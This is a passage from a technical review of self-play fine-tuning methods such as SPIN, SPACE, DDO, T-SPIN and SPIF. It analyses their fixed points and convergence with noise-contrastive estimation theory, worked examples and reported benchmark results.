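Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn the task from less data. Training on its rankings then limits the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Consistent with this explanation, the advantage shrank to about one point for two-word summaries. It disappeared when the reward was word overlap with a particular reference summary, a reward that is as hard to learn as the summary itself.

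But SPIN has no separate reward model. Its score is the policy's own log-ratio, which by the same argument is as hard to learn as the policy. If the hypothesis is right, methods that do learn a separate reward from demonstrations should have an advantage, and Zeng and colleagues report results consistent with this. On UltraChat, such a method raised the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 5.37 to 6.33 and then 6.60. From the same starting model, SPIN reached 6.16 in its first round and fell to 3.29 in its second. In the original SPIN run, however, the MT-Bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 over three rounds.

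The best-supported explanations for SPIN's gain are unequal set-ups, which are documented, and old samples, whose effect follows from the loss. An experiment could separate them by keeping the data, optimiser and number of updates fixed while renewing the samples at shorter and shorter intervals. If old samples cause the gain, it should shrink towards zero as the interval approaches one gradient step.

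### The choice of contrast distribution

The current model is only one possible source of losing responses. In NCE, training recovers p with any noise distribution q that covers the data, because the classifier compares π with q itself. The choice of q affects only how accurate the estimate is for a given number of samples.

Researchers often assume that the best noise is the data distribution, since it makes the classification hardest. With q = p and ν noise samples per data sample, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 1/ν times that of maximum likelihood, or twice as large when ν = 1. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022), in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, prove that a different q does better in two limiting cases, when q is very close to p and when noise samples far outnumber the data. For a model with one parameter, the best choice is

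q(y) ∝ p(y) |g(y)|,

where g(y) is the derivative of log π(y) with respect to the parameter, taken at its true value. This favours responses whose probability is sensitive to the parameter.

Suppose the model in the example keeps the features 2, 0 and −1 but has p as its base, so that it can match the data. Then g is 1.2 for A, −0.8 for B and −1.8 for C, and the best noise distribution is (0.50, 0.20, 0.30). When noise samples are plentiful, using this distribution instead of q = p reduces the noise samples' contribution to the variance by only 8%. The difference can be larger in other problems. For estimating the variance of a Gaussian from equal numbers of data and noise samples, Chehab and colleagues find that the best Gaussian noise has 3.84 times the variance of the data. *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* nevertheless concludes that noise chosen to match the data distribution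 is probably optimal or close to it in practice.

*"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood* (2024) shows that, under mild conditions, the NCE gradient also approaches the likelihood gradient as the weight on the noise term grows, even if the noise distribution q never changes.

These results do not apply directly to DPO, whose score contains π_ref instead of q. In a single round at β = 1, any q other than π_ref moves the optimum away from p. The score also matters for the method in *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models* (2018), which creates each noise sample from a data point, for instance by altering it slightly. If changing a into b is as likely as changing b into a, then a beats b with odds p(a)/p(b). A policy with the score log π would learn p from such pairs. With DPO's score at β = 1, the optimum would instead be proportional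 to π_ref(y)p(y), which is (0.345, 0.310, 0.345) in the example.

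## SPACE and DDO: classifying each output as data or sample

SPIN trains on pairs, each with one data output and one sample. Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), the method that Goodfellow's self-contrastive estimation adapts, classifies each output separately as data or noise. SPACE (self-play via noise-contrastive estimation, 2025) applies NCE to language models, and DDO (direct discriminative optimization, 2025) applies it to image models. Both use samples from a frozen copy of the model as the noise. In theory, one exactly solved round of either method ends at p if the scale is 1, as a SPIN round does at β = 1. At any other scale, a single round of any of the three methods misses p.

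### A classifier built from the policy

Like the pairwise classifier, an NCE classifier estimates a density ratio. When it is trained on equal numbers of outputs from the data distribution p and a noise distribution q, the optimal classifier's log-odds that an output y is data are log(p(y)/q(y)). *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan, 2016) shows that the same kind of classifier underlies generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network classifies images as real or generated and another learns to generate images that the first classifies as real.

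NCE builds the classifier from the model itself by using log(π/q) as the log-odds. If the noise comes from π_ref, this is DPO's score at β = 1, s(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The loss is the ordinary logistic loss of a classifier, with one average over the data and one over samples from π_ref:

L = −E_p[ log σ(s(y)) ] − E_ref[ log σ(−s(y)) ].

Its slope in the score of a single response y is

π_ref(y) σ(s(y)) − p(y) σ(−s(y)),

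which is zero when e^(s(y)) = p(y)/π_ref(y), or π(y) = p(y). One policy can meet this condition for every response at once, because the probabilities in p sum to one. The loss is convex in the scores, so this policy is the minimum.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data (p) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Starting model (π_ref) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Probability that the output is data | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
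| Score at the minimum | 0.92 | 0 | −0.92 |

Substituting π = p into the loss gives its lowest value,

2 log 2 − 2 JSD(p, π_ref).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence JSD(p, q) is the average of KL(p‖m) and KL(q‖m), where m is the equal mixture of p and q. In the example, m is (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) and the divergence is 0.066. The loss starts at 2 log 2, about 1.39, because every score is zero, and it can fall to 1.25. The loss could not fall if the model already matched the data.

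Here a falling loss does say something about the distance from p. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, prove that

L − L* ≤ KL(p‖π) ≤ C √(L − L*),

where L* is the lowest loss and C depends on how far the log-ratios between π, π_ref and p can stray from zero. For the starting model in the example, the bounds are 0.13 and 0.96, and the true divergence is 0.275. For long responses the upper bound is useless, since C grows exponentially with the largest log-ratio. Developers also don't know L*, which depends on p.

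Since π_ref e^s = π, the gradient simplifies to

∇L = Σ σ(−s(y)) ( π(y) − p(y) ) ∇log π(y).

A step against this gradient raises the log-probability of responses that the current model under-produces and lowers that of responses it over-produces. *SPACE* states the gradient as Theorem 1, but the bracket there contains the old model π_t where the proof has π. With π_t, the gradient would generally not be zero at p.

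### Why the scale must be 1

Adding the same constant to every score leaves a pairwise loss unchanged, so DPO can reach its optimal margins at any β by letting the normalisation Z absorb the constant. The single-output loss has no such freedom. With the score β log(π/π_ref), the slope vanishes for every response only if

π(y) = π_ref(y) ( p(y)/π_ref(y) )^(1/β),

without a Z. At β = 0.5 this would give A, B and C the probabilities 1.25, 0.30 and 0.08, which sum to 1.63. No policy attains them, so training ends at a compromise.

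| β | Sum of the required probabilities | Optimum of the single-output loss | Optimum of the pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 | (0.34, 0.32, 0.34) | (0.34, 0.32, 0.34) |
| 1 | 1 | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) |
| 0.5 | 1.63 | (0.68, 0.24, 0.07) | (0.77, 0.18, 0.05) |
| 0.1 | 1,908 | (0.89, 0.11, 0.00005) | (0.9998, 0.0002, 0.00000003) |

At small β, the single-output loss overshoots p less than the pairwise loss does. At β = 0.5, KL(p‖π) is 0.11 for the single-output loss and 0.21 for the pairwise loss.

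The advantage disappears near p, where the required probabilities sum to almost exactly one. Each exact round there multiplies the log-ratio errors by about 1 − 1/β, the same factor as in SPIN, so repeated rounds of the single-output loss are also unstable at p when β is below 1/2.

### What SPACE's theorems establish

SPACE uses a scale of 1 and replaces π_ref with the newly trained model after every round. It also allows μ samples per data output. The extra samples make any given output less likely to be data, so SPACE subtracts log μ from the log-odds, which keeps the optimum at p.

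The policy that minimises the loss equals p (Theorem 2). If π_t = p, the next round also ends at p (Theorem 3). The proof of Theorem 3 assumes that the sample and the data output are identical, but the theorem doesn't need this assumption because it follows from Theorem 2, which holds for any π_t that covers the data.

Exact SPIN rounds at β = 1 also have the properties in the two theorems, which *SPACE* presents as an advantage over SPIN. The conditions are the same: a realizable p, unlimited data and exact minimisation. At the start of each round, all scores are zero, so both losses give every output weight 1/2. With one sample per data output and the same β, the first gradient on a given batch is therefore identical. The updates differ only once the scores change, because SPIN then weights both outputs in a pair by their margin, while SPACE weights each output by its own score.

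### Whether SPIN's loss becomes constant

*SPACE* attributes SPIN's instability to the form of its loss. It argues that as the samples improve, the sample y′ becomes identical to the data output y. The margin is then zero for every policy, so the loss is constant and any policy minimises it. *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, largely by the same researchers, repeats the argument.

It is correct for a pair of identical outputs, but two distributions can match without their draws being identical. If π_t = p in the running example, two independent draws are identical only 38% of the time, and long responses almost never are. The pairs that differ keep the policy at p. The average logistic loss is not constant: at β = 1 it is 0.693 at p and 0.810 at the starting model. As shown for SPIN, only p minimises it on the responses that p covers.

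For a given β, a small change in the policy away from the match raises both losses equally, by about a quarter of the variance of the scores.

The charge does hold for the linear loss, which is the same for every policy when data and samples have the same distribution. It also holds for the formula that *SPACE* prints for SPIN, which applies the function ℓ to each score separately and subtracts the results. The two averages then cancel for every policy when the distributions match. SPIN itself applies ℓ to the difference between the scores, as the formula in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* shows.

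When a prompt has a single correct answer and the model always gives it, every pair for that prompt is identical and SPIN gets no gradient from it. Updates for other prompts may then change the answer, and SPIN can't correct this until the next round draws new samples. SPACE's two terms for an identical pair pull its score back towards zero, which counteracts such changes within the round.

A more general weakness is that training is noisy near the match, where the average gradient vanishes but the gradients of individual pairs do not. SPACE also has this problem, because its gradient at the start of a round is the same as SPIN's.

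### Falling scores for data outputs

As in ordinary DPO, the chosen responses can become less likely while the loss improves. *SPACE* reports that this happened in the first round of SPIN, whereas the scores of data outputs rose in the first round of SPACE.

These scores show whether the policy is approaching p, because the average of log(π/π_t) over data outputs equals

KL(p‖π_t) − KL(p‖π).

If the average log-ratio of data outputs falls below zero, the policy is farther from p than at the start of the round. The curves come from training outputs, which usually score higher than unseen ones, so SPIN's policy had probably moved away from the data by this measure. Overshooting is one possible cause. In the running example, one exact SPIN round at β = 0.1 gives an average of −4.8.

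In SPACE's second and third rounds, the scores of data outputs stayed near zero while those of samples kept falling. The SPACE paper suggests that the model had found a potential optimum and was exploring around it. If the model had matched the data, exact training would have left the sample scores at zero too. Their continued decline means that the model either still differed from the data or was learning to recognise the particular samples it trained on.

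### SPACE against SPIN in experiments

The main experiment starts from Mistral-7B, a pre-trained model without instruction tuning, and uses 50,000 prompts and responses from UltraChat. Each round generates one new sample per prompt and trains for two epochs. A second experiment starts from the fine-tuned Zephyr-7B model from the original SPIN runs. The table gives the average score on ten benchmarks.

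| Round | SPACE, Mistral-7B | SPIN, Mistral-7B | SPACE, Zephyr-7B | SPIN, Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 48.42 | 48.42 | 44.88 | 44.88 |
| 1 | 50.18 | 48.51 | 47.42 | 46.69 |
| 2 | 51.48 | 47.82 | 48.06 | 47.53 |
| 3 | 51.83 | 49.33 | 48.46 | 48.25 |
| 4 | 52.03 | 48.61 | 48.69 | 47.78 |
| 5 | 52.43 | 48.57 | 49.00 | 47.26 |

On Mistral-7B, SPACE improved in every round, while SPIN peaked in the third. Three benchmarks account for about three quarters of SPACE's gain: the instruction-following test IFEval (from 23.6 to 35.9), TruthfulQA (42.6 to 51.9) and GSM8K (37.7 to 46.0). On Zephyr-7B, the methods were 0.2 points apart after three rounds, and most of the final gap comes from SPIN's later decline.

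In this comparison, SPACE and SPIN may differ in the scale as well as the form of the loss. SPACE's scale is 1, but the description of the experiments gives no β for SPIN. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 in their first three rounds. If the comparison kept that value, SPIN's updates would have weakened much more slowly than at β = 1. After a pair's log-odds have changed by 2, its weight is 0.45 at β = 0.1 and 0.12 at β = 1. With the smaller β, the policy could move much farther in each round and overshoot p, which would explain both the falling scores of data outputs and the late decline in benchmark results.

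The published results don't show whether the gap between SPIN and SPACE comes from the pairwise loss or the scale β. Self-play versions of two other pairwise losses, IPO and SimPO, also failed to improve steadily. The pairwise form might be the cause, but each loss also has its own scale settings. Running SPIN at β = 1 and the single-output loss at β = 0.1 would separate the two effects. If SPIN at β = 1 improved as steadily as SPACE, the gap would be due to the scale. The theory gives no reason to expect a large difference at equal β, at least near the match.

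Variation between runs adds uncertainty. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* also reports five rounds of SPIN on Zephyr-7B. Its third-round scores are identical to those in *SPACE* on the benchmarks that both papers report, but its fifth-round IFEval score is 22.9, while *SPACE* reports 11.8 for SPIN. The SPACE method's IFEval score, 16.8, lies between the two.

Tripling the number of samples per data output raised the first-round average on Mistral-7B from 50.18 to 51.25, but by the third round both versions scored 51.83. This fits the theory, in which μ affects training noise but not the optimum. When the model was trained for more epochs on the first round's samples, its performance levelled off below the second-round result, as it had for SPIN.

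SPACE with 50,000 data outputs also scored higher than supervised fine-tuning with 200,000. As with SPIN, the benchmark gap doesn't show which method came closer to p. This is also hard to judge from outputs. In one published example, the third-round model was asked which song a singer had dedicated to his grandfather, and it gave the dataset's response word for word. It could have memorised the response or learned a distribution in which this wording is common.

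### Direct Discriminative Optimization for images

Zheng and colleagues derive the same loss from GANs. A GAN trains a separate classifier and generator. DDO instead uses log(π/π_ref) as the classifier, so training it also trains the generator, π. By their Theorem 3.1, π = p minimizes the loss if model capacity is unlimited.

In practice they change the loss. The log-likelihood of an image can be in the thousands, which would saturate σ at once, so they multiply the log-ratio by a β between 0.01 and 0.1. They also multiply the sample term by a weight α, typically between 0.5 and 50. Theorem 3.3 says that for a certain α the optimum is proportional to

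π_ref^(1 − 1/β) p^(1/β),

the same as for one round of SPIN. The required α makes the probabilities sum to one. In the running example at β = 0.5 it is √1.63, about 1.28, and the optimum becomes (0.77, 0.18, 0.05). For other values of α the optimum has no closed form. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a small β can overshoot the data, and they choose α and β by searching over a grid.

Unlike SPACE's μ, the weight α comes without a correction to the log-odds, so a large α can make p unstable. Suppose a tabular policy already equals p, and so does π_ref. Expanding the loss around this point shows that p is a local maximum when

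α > (2 + β)/(2 − β),

which is 1.02 at β = 0.02. With so much weight on the sample term, the loss falls when most samples become less likely and the freed probability goes to a few responses. Zheng and colleagues used β = 0.02 and α between 10 and 100 for VAR, a model that generates images as sequences of tokens. At these settings, a fully trained run would not end at p.

However, each training round used less than 1% of the iterations of pre-training, and the checkpoint with the best image quality became the reference model for the next round. Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise in many steps, and their exact likelihood takes a lot of compute to calculate. DDO therefore makes a further approximation for these models, replacing the log-ratio with a difference in denoising error at one random noise level.

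The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing the mean and covariance of image features between generated and real images. Lower scores are better. Guidance is a common technique that improves image quality but requires extra computation. The scores below are for sampling without it.

| Model | Dataset | Rounds | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM (diffusion) | CIFAR-10, no class labels | 12 | 1.97 | 1.38 |
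| EDM (diffusion) | CIFAR-10, with class labels | 16 | 1.85 | 1.30 |
| EDM2-S (diffusion) | ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 24 | 1.60 | 0.97 |
| EDM2-L (diffusion) | ImageNet, 512 × 512 | 28 | 1.96 | 1.26 |
| VAR-d16 (autoregressive) | ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 2 | 11.33 | 3.12 |
| VAR-d30 (autoregressive) | ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 2 | 4.74 | 1.79 |

FID depends on the whole set of generated images, so it is better evidence about a distribution than a multiple-choice benchmark. But it compares only feature means and covariances, which can be the same for two different distributions. Zheng and colleagues also used FID to select checkpoints in every round.

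The DDO paper attributes the gains to the models' limited capacity. Maximum likelihood penalises a model heavily for giving any training image a very low probability, so a limited model spreads its probability too widely, and DDO concentrates it again. Further maximum-likelihood training did not improve the EDM model. The VAR results fit this account, because sampling tricks that discard unlikely tokens had already lowered the FID of VAR-d16 from 11.33 to 3.62 without further training. Most of DDO's improvement on that model could therefore come from sharpening the distribution.

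### DDO in diffusion language models

*Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses DDO to speed up language models that start from a fully masked text and fill in the tokens over many steps. Filling several tokens per step is faster but less accurate, because the model chooses them independently. The method, T3D, trains a student on texts and intermediate states that the same model generates using the full number of steps. The distribution p is therefore the slow model's own output, which the student tries to reproduce in fewer steps.

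T3D draws its samples from a recent copy of the student, which it replaces every 10 updates, much more often than SPACE does. T3D's loss, as written, also averages the log-ratios before applying σ, whereas DDO averages them afterwards. As a result, p no longer minimizes the loss in a single round unless the copy already matches p, because the sample term pushes the student past p. Frequent replacement limits this effect. At each replacement, the average gradient is again proportional to the maximum-likelihood gradient.

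With four tokens per step, T3D raised the average accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model SDAR-4B-Chat on mathematics and coding benchmarks from 21.4% to 39.7%. In an ablation at the same speed, a maximum-likelihood loss on the slow model's outputs raised accuracy from 16.8% to 38.8%, and using DDO instead raised it to 43.2%. Zhang and colleagues then reached 45.0% by adding a term that gives more weight to tokens decoded early.

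The student could become more accurate at speed without matching the slow model. When Zhang and colleagues returned the students to one token per step, the version trained with DDO alone solved only 12% of MATH500 problems, compared with 68% for the original model and 69% for the version trained with the additional term.

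## T-SPIN: removing the reference policy from the score

SPIN, SPACE and DDO score a response by how much its probability has changed relative to π_ref. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* proposes T-SPIN (triplet-based self-play fine-tuning), which scores a response by its probability alone. Without π_ref in the score, p is generally not a fixed point. When each round is optimized exactly, training converges to a distribution flatter than p or, at some settings, does not converge.

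### The triplet loss

Each T-SPIN training example has three responses to the same prompt: y from the data, y′ from the current model π_t, and y₀ from the initial model π₀. Developers sample y₀ once and y′ again in every round. The score is s(y) = α log π(y), and the loss is

L = E[ ℓ( s(y) − s(y′) ) + λ ℓ( s(y′) − s(y₀) ) ],

where ℓ is the logistic loss. The current term, on the left, ranks the data output above the current sample. The historical term ranks the current sample above the initial one, with weight λ (the paper's symbol for this weight is β). The defaults are α = 1 and λ = 0.1, except that λ is zero in the first round, when y′ and y₀ come from the same model.

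The paper gives two reasons for this design. The historical term is meant to address the mistaken objection, also made in *SPACE*, that SPIN's loss becomes constant once samples match the data. At that point, new samples still differ from the initial model's, so the term keeps supplying a gradient.

The other reason is a mismatch between training and generation. SPIN can score a data output above a sample even though the model is still less likely to generate the data output. This happened in nearly half of the training pairs in SPIN's second round. But it isn't a fault if the aim is to match p, because a model that matched p would give the data output a lower probability than an independent sample in half of all pairs, excluding ties.

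The theory consists of two results. Proposition 1 shows that the policy with the highest expected score plus α times its entropy is proportional to e^(s/α). If s = α log π, this policy is π itself, so minimising one loss trains both the classifier and the generator. Theorem 1 writes out the gradient of the loss. Neither result says where the gradient vanishes or whether the rounds converge. (The appendix also misprints the derivative of the logistic loss as −σ(x) instead of −σ(−x), which would give the most weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly.)

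### Where the current term leads

With λ = 0, the scores fit log(p/π_t) plus a constant, as in SPIN. But the score is now α log π, so the exact minimum is

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ ( p(y)/π_t(y) )^(1/α).

If π_t = p, the ratio is 1 for every response, and the round ends at the uniform distribution over the responses that p covers. The labels carry no information at that point, so all these responses get the same score, and without π_ref in the score, equal scores mean equal probabilities.

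Setting π_(t+1) = π_t gives the fixed point

π(y) ∝ p(y)^(1/(1+α)),

a flattened version of p. Each exact round multiplies the error in the log-odds by −1/α, so the rounds converge only for α above 1. The table shows the running example at α = 2, with probabilities in the order A, B, C.

| Round | Starting from the initial model | Starting from p |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.20, 0.30, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) |
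| 1 | (0.49, 0.31, 0.20) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| 2 | (0.34, 0.33, 0.34) | (0.42, 0.32, 0.26) |
| 3 | (0.41, 0.32, 0.26) | (0.37, 0.33, 0.30) |
| 4 | (0.37, 0.33, 0.30) | (0.39, 0.33, 0.28) |
| Limit | (0.39, 0.33, 0.29) | (0.39, 0.33, 0.29) |

From the initial model, the first round happens to land almost exactly on p, and the second moves away again. At the default α = 1, the update is p/π_t, rescaled, so the policy returns to its starting point after two rounds and would alternate forever between (0.20, 0.30, 0.50) and (0.64, 0.26, 0.10).

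A smaller α brings the fixed point closer to p but makes exact rounds unstable. Drawing fresh samples at every gradient step removes the instability without moving the fixed point, provided the steps are small. At α = 0.1, this training loop would converge to (0.48, 0.30, 0.21). It would still differ from maximum likelihood, because the pair weights depend on the current log-probabilities and don't start at 1/2.

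### Adding the historical term

When π_t = p, the current sample y′ also comes from p. The winner in both terms is then a draw from p, and the loser comes from p in one and from π₀ in the other. The loss is therefore the same, up to a factor, as a pairwise loss whose losers come from a mixture of p and π₀ in proportion 1 to λ. An exact round that starts at p ends at

π(y) ∝ [ p(y) / ( p(y) + λπ₀(y) ) ]^(1/α).

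At the default settings, the example moves from p to (0.36, 0.34, 0.30), which is still close to uniform. The historical term pushes probability back towards A, but too weakly to cancel the flattening.

A larger λ would not solve the problem. For the two terms to cancel at α = 1, p(y) + λπ₀(y) must be the same for every response. In the example, this sum is equal for A and C only if λ = 1, and for A and B only if λ = 2. No combination of positive α and λ works for all three responses. With the defaults and n possible responses, no initial model can make p a fixed point if p assigns any response a probability above 1.1/n.

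The historical term makes the rounds more stable. Near the fixed point, the current term reverses each error, and the historical term partly offsets the reversal. In the example at α = 1 and λ = 0.1, errors shrink by roughly a fifth per round instead of persisting, and the fixed point is about (0.42, 0.32, 0.25). At α = 2, the fixed point is (0.39, 0.33, 0.28), almost the same as without the historical term.

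### Training that stops early

These results apply to rounds that reach their exact minimum, which actual T-SPIN rounds evidently don't. With exact minimisation and the current term alone, α = 0.1 would multiply log-odds errors by −10, but the researchers tried values of α from 0.1 to 1.0 in the second round and found little difference in benchmark scores.

As in SPIN, the logistic loss probably stops training well before the fixed point. At α = 1, a pair's gradient has almost vanished once the data output is 5 nats more likely than the sample (a nat is one unit of natural log-probability). For a long response this is a tiny difference per token, and almost nothing then pushes the model further towards a uniform distribution. A short run could therefore finish closer to p than the fixed point is, as the first round in the table does, or it could finish farther away. The fixed-point calculation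 shows that a model that reached p would drift away from it with further training.

### Experiments

The researchers trained Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B on 50,000 UltraChat examples and averaged their scores on ten benchmarks. For comparison, they fine-tuned each model on the full dataset of 200,000 examples, which gave averages of 42.01 and 44.17, respectively.

| Round | SPIN, Zephyr | T-SPIN, Zephyr | T-SPIN with λ = 0, Zephyr | SPIN, Mistral | T-SPIN, Mistral |
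|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 38.56 | 38.56 | 38.56 | 42.51 | 42.51 |
| 1 | 40.07 | 39.75 | 39.75 | 42.60 | 42.71 |
| 2 | 39.84 | 42.56 | 39.45 | 42.52 | 43.32 |
| 3 | 41.14 | 42.79 | 41.63 | 42.30 | 43.56 |
| 4 | 40.92 | 43.23 | 41.64 | 41.30 | 44.90 |
| 5 | 40.62 | 43.47 | 41.79 | 42.32 | 45.02 |

T-SPIN improved in every round on both models, while SPIN fluctuated. Nearly 90% of the gain on Zephyr came from GSM8K, which rose from 25.9 to 40.7, and IFEval, which rose from 2.8 to 31.1. IFEval also accounts for most of T-SPIN's lead over supervised fine-tuning on four times the data. Supervised fine-tuning scored 19.3 on IFEval but beat T-SPIN on GSM8K with 42.3. When both methods used 50,000 examples, T-SPIN reached 42.56 after two rounds and supervised fine-tuning reached 40.65 after two epochs.

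Without the historical term, the GSM8K score went from 36.2 to 29.9, then 39.0, 41.7 and 38.1. These swings are consistent with the historical term damping oscillations, though they lack the regular alternation that exact rounds would produce at α = 1.

The log-likelihoods give more information about the distribution. In T-SPIN, data outputs had a higher average log-likelihood than samples in each of the first three rounds. In SPIN, their average was higher in the first round and lower in the next two. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* treats a higher average for data outputs as desirable, but the two averages would be equal if the policy and the sampler both matched p.

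A flattened policy produces a positive gap. At the fixed point for α = 2 without the historical term, the average log-probability is −1.06 for data outputs and −1.09 for the model's own samples. A policy that has overshot p, such as (0.77, 0.18, 0.05), produces a negative gap, with averages of −1.24 and −0.66. The two methods may therefore have missed p in opposite directions, although memorisation could also raise the likelihood of data outputs that the model trained on.

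### Why the scores can improve anyway

Raising every probability to the same power and rescaling does not change their order, so the flattened fixed point ranks A above B and B above C, as p does. Like a policy that has overshot p, it would get full marks on a multiple-choice benchmark. It would also get full marks on a test that takes the single most likely answer, at least if the decoder finds that answer. IFEval checks whether an output obeys instructions such as a minimum length, which many distributions can satisfy equally well.

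One of the paper's ablations illustrates the difference between scoring well and matching p. It keeps the triplets but puts π_t back into the score as the reference policy. At a fixed point of this version all margins are zero, which gives

π = ( p − λπ₀ ) / ( 1 − λ ).

In the example, the fixed point of the version with the reference policy is (0.53, 0.30, 0.17), with KL(p‖π) = 0.004, compared with 0.014 for T-SPIN at its default settings. But this version had lower average scores than T-SPIN in the experiments, so if the fixed points roughly indicate where these runs were heading, the version heading closer to p scored worse.

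### SimPO and other scores without a reference policy

T-SPIN's argument about training and generation comes from work on judged pairs. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed the score (β/|y|) log π(y), where |y| is the number of tokens, and the loss

L = −E[ log σ( s(y_w) − s(y_l) − γ ) ],

where γ is a target margin. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, the method won 21.5% of length-controlled comparisons from a Mistral-7B base, against 15.1% for DPO. Without the division by length, its win rate fell to 11.9% and the model produced long, repetitive text. T-SPIN's score has no such division.

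*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that dropping π_ref is equivalent to making it uniform. The method adds a supervised term on the chosen outputs to keep the model near them. With provenance labels, this term would pull the fixed point towards p but not onto it, because only the supervised gradient vanishes at p. *RainbowPO* (2024) interprets SimPO's γ as a hidden reference policy that favours every winner over its loser by the same length-normalised log-ratio.

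*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) tested the plain score β log π on judged pairs and showed that it corresponds to maximising reward plus β times the policy's entropy. With a Bradley–Terry judge, the optimum is proportional to e^(r/β) and does not depend on the starting model. The best run used β = 100 and scored 12.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.3 for DPO, and its outputs were twice as long.

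In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) derived SimPO from the same objective, except for its length normalisation and margin, which they describe as practical additions. They then optimised the objective online, using a separate reward model to score summaries written by Pythia models and replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. At a learning rate of 10^(−6), training with the KL penalty was stable, but with the entropy bonus models of all three sizes over-optimised, exploiting the reward model at the expense of quality. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did so even at 5 × 10^(−8), with each of the six entropy weights. The 1-billion-parameter model trained well at 10^(−7), but did about as well without the entropy bonus.

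Çağatan and Akgün attribute the failures to the lack of a restoring force. A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from π_ref, whereas an entropy bonus grows as the sampled responses become less likely, regardless of how far the policy is from π_ref. They ran each setting only once, so the differences between model sizes are uncertain. The failures also come from reinforcement learning with a reward model, rather than from SimPO's own loss applied to fresh samples. T-SPIN does generate new samples, but it has no separate reward model to exploit, and the data output is always the preferred response in the current comparison.

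Offline training can also fail. Çağatan and Akgün found that SimPO on fixed pairs over-optimised a 1-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 10^(−6) for every γ, but worked well at 2 × 10^(−7). In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained all the parameters of two Llama base models with SimPO. After about three quarters of an epoch, 0.7% of samples from one model and 30% from the other were degenerate, mostly repetitive or nearly empty. With three times as much training, these figures rose to 80% and 86%, even though the models ranked held-out pairs more accurately than before. When training started from a supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, the longer run did not collapse, but a reward model scored its outputs higher than the checkpoint's on only 34% of prompts, down from 63% after the shorter run.

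Li, Javanmardi and colleagues conclude that a reference policy is not what prevents collapse, because adding one to a similar per-token loss left 99% of samples degenerate. They attribute the difference to the margin at which each loss's gradient fades, which is about 2.4 nats per token for SimPO and 0.3 for DPO at β = 0.1. By the same calculation, the margin for T-SPIN at α = 1 is only about 0.03 nats per token for a response of average length in their data, which could help explain why its runs stayed stable without a reference policy.

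## SPIF: self-play as an imitation game with bounded scores

Unlike T-SPIN, SPIF (self-play imitation finetuning) keeps the reference policy in the score. It replaces SPIN's logistic loss with a squared loss, which keeps every response's score bounded even when a round is solved exactly. Li and colleagues propose SPIF in the same paper as the KL contraction lemma for SPIN. SPIF's fixed point is p, and exactly solved rounds converge to it if the settings c and β satisfy cβ > 1/4.

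### The imitation game

Imitation learning trains an agent, often a robot, to copy recorded behaviour. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, turned the task into a game. As in the game behind SPIN, one player picks a score f and the other a policy, with the expert's behaviour in the role of the data. Li and colleagues write the game as

max over f, min over π of g( E_p[f] − E_π[f] ) − ψ(f),

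where g is an increasing function called the link and ψ is a penalty on large scores. Without a penalty or a cap, the first player could separate data from samples ever further by multiplying f by a larger number.

With the identity link, g(t) = t, the penalty ψ determines which statistical distance the policy minimises. Once the first player has found the best f, the value of the game depends only on p and π and is the distance between them. Ho and Ermon prove that, in general, this distance is the convex conjugate of ψ, meaning the largest value of Σ (p(y) − π(y)) f(y) − ψ(f) over all f. Their own penalty gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

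The table shows three other cases. Here χ²(a‖b) = Σ (a − b)²/b is the chi-squared divergence, and M = (p + π)/2 is the equal mixture of data and samples. IQ-Learn and LS-IQ are imitation methods for control tasks.

| Method | Penalty | Best score | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SPIN | zero for scores between −R and R, infinite outside | R if p > π, −R if p < π | 2R times total variation |
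| IQ-Learn | c E_p[f²] | (1 − π/p)/(2c) | χ²(π‖p)/(4c) |
| LS-IQ, SPIF | (c/2)( E_p[f²] + E_π[f²] ) | (p − π)/(c(p + π)) | χ²(p‖M)/c |

Li and colleagues also list ordinary SPIN, with a logistic link, a cap R that can be arbitrarily large, and the KL divergence as its distance. The KL entry doesn't follow from the game as written. The link is an increasing function of the difference between two averages, so it doesn't change the best f or the best π. The capped game therefore minimises total variation under either link.

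SPIN applies the logistic loss to each pair before averaging, so it measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between original and reversed pairs. *On Relativistic f-Divergences* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2019) proves that logistic, squared and hinge losses on score differences all define divergences, which are zero only when the two distributions match. Li and colleagues rely on the contraction lemma for the KL entry, but the KL divergence goes to zero in any procedure that converges to p, whatever distance its loss measures.

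### Why the score is bounded

Under SPIF's penalty, a response y contributes

(p − π) f − (c/2)(p + π) f²

to the first player's objective. This is a parabola in f with its peak at

f(y) = (1/c) (p(y) − π(y)) / (p(y) + π(y)).

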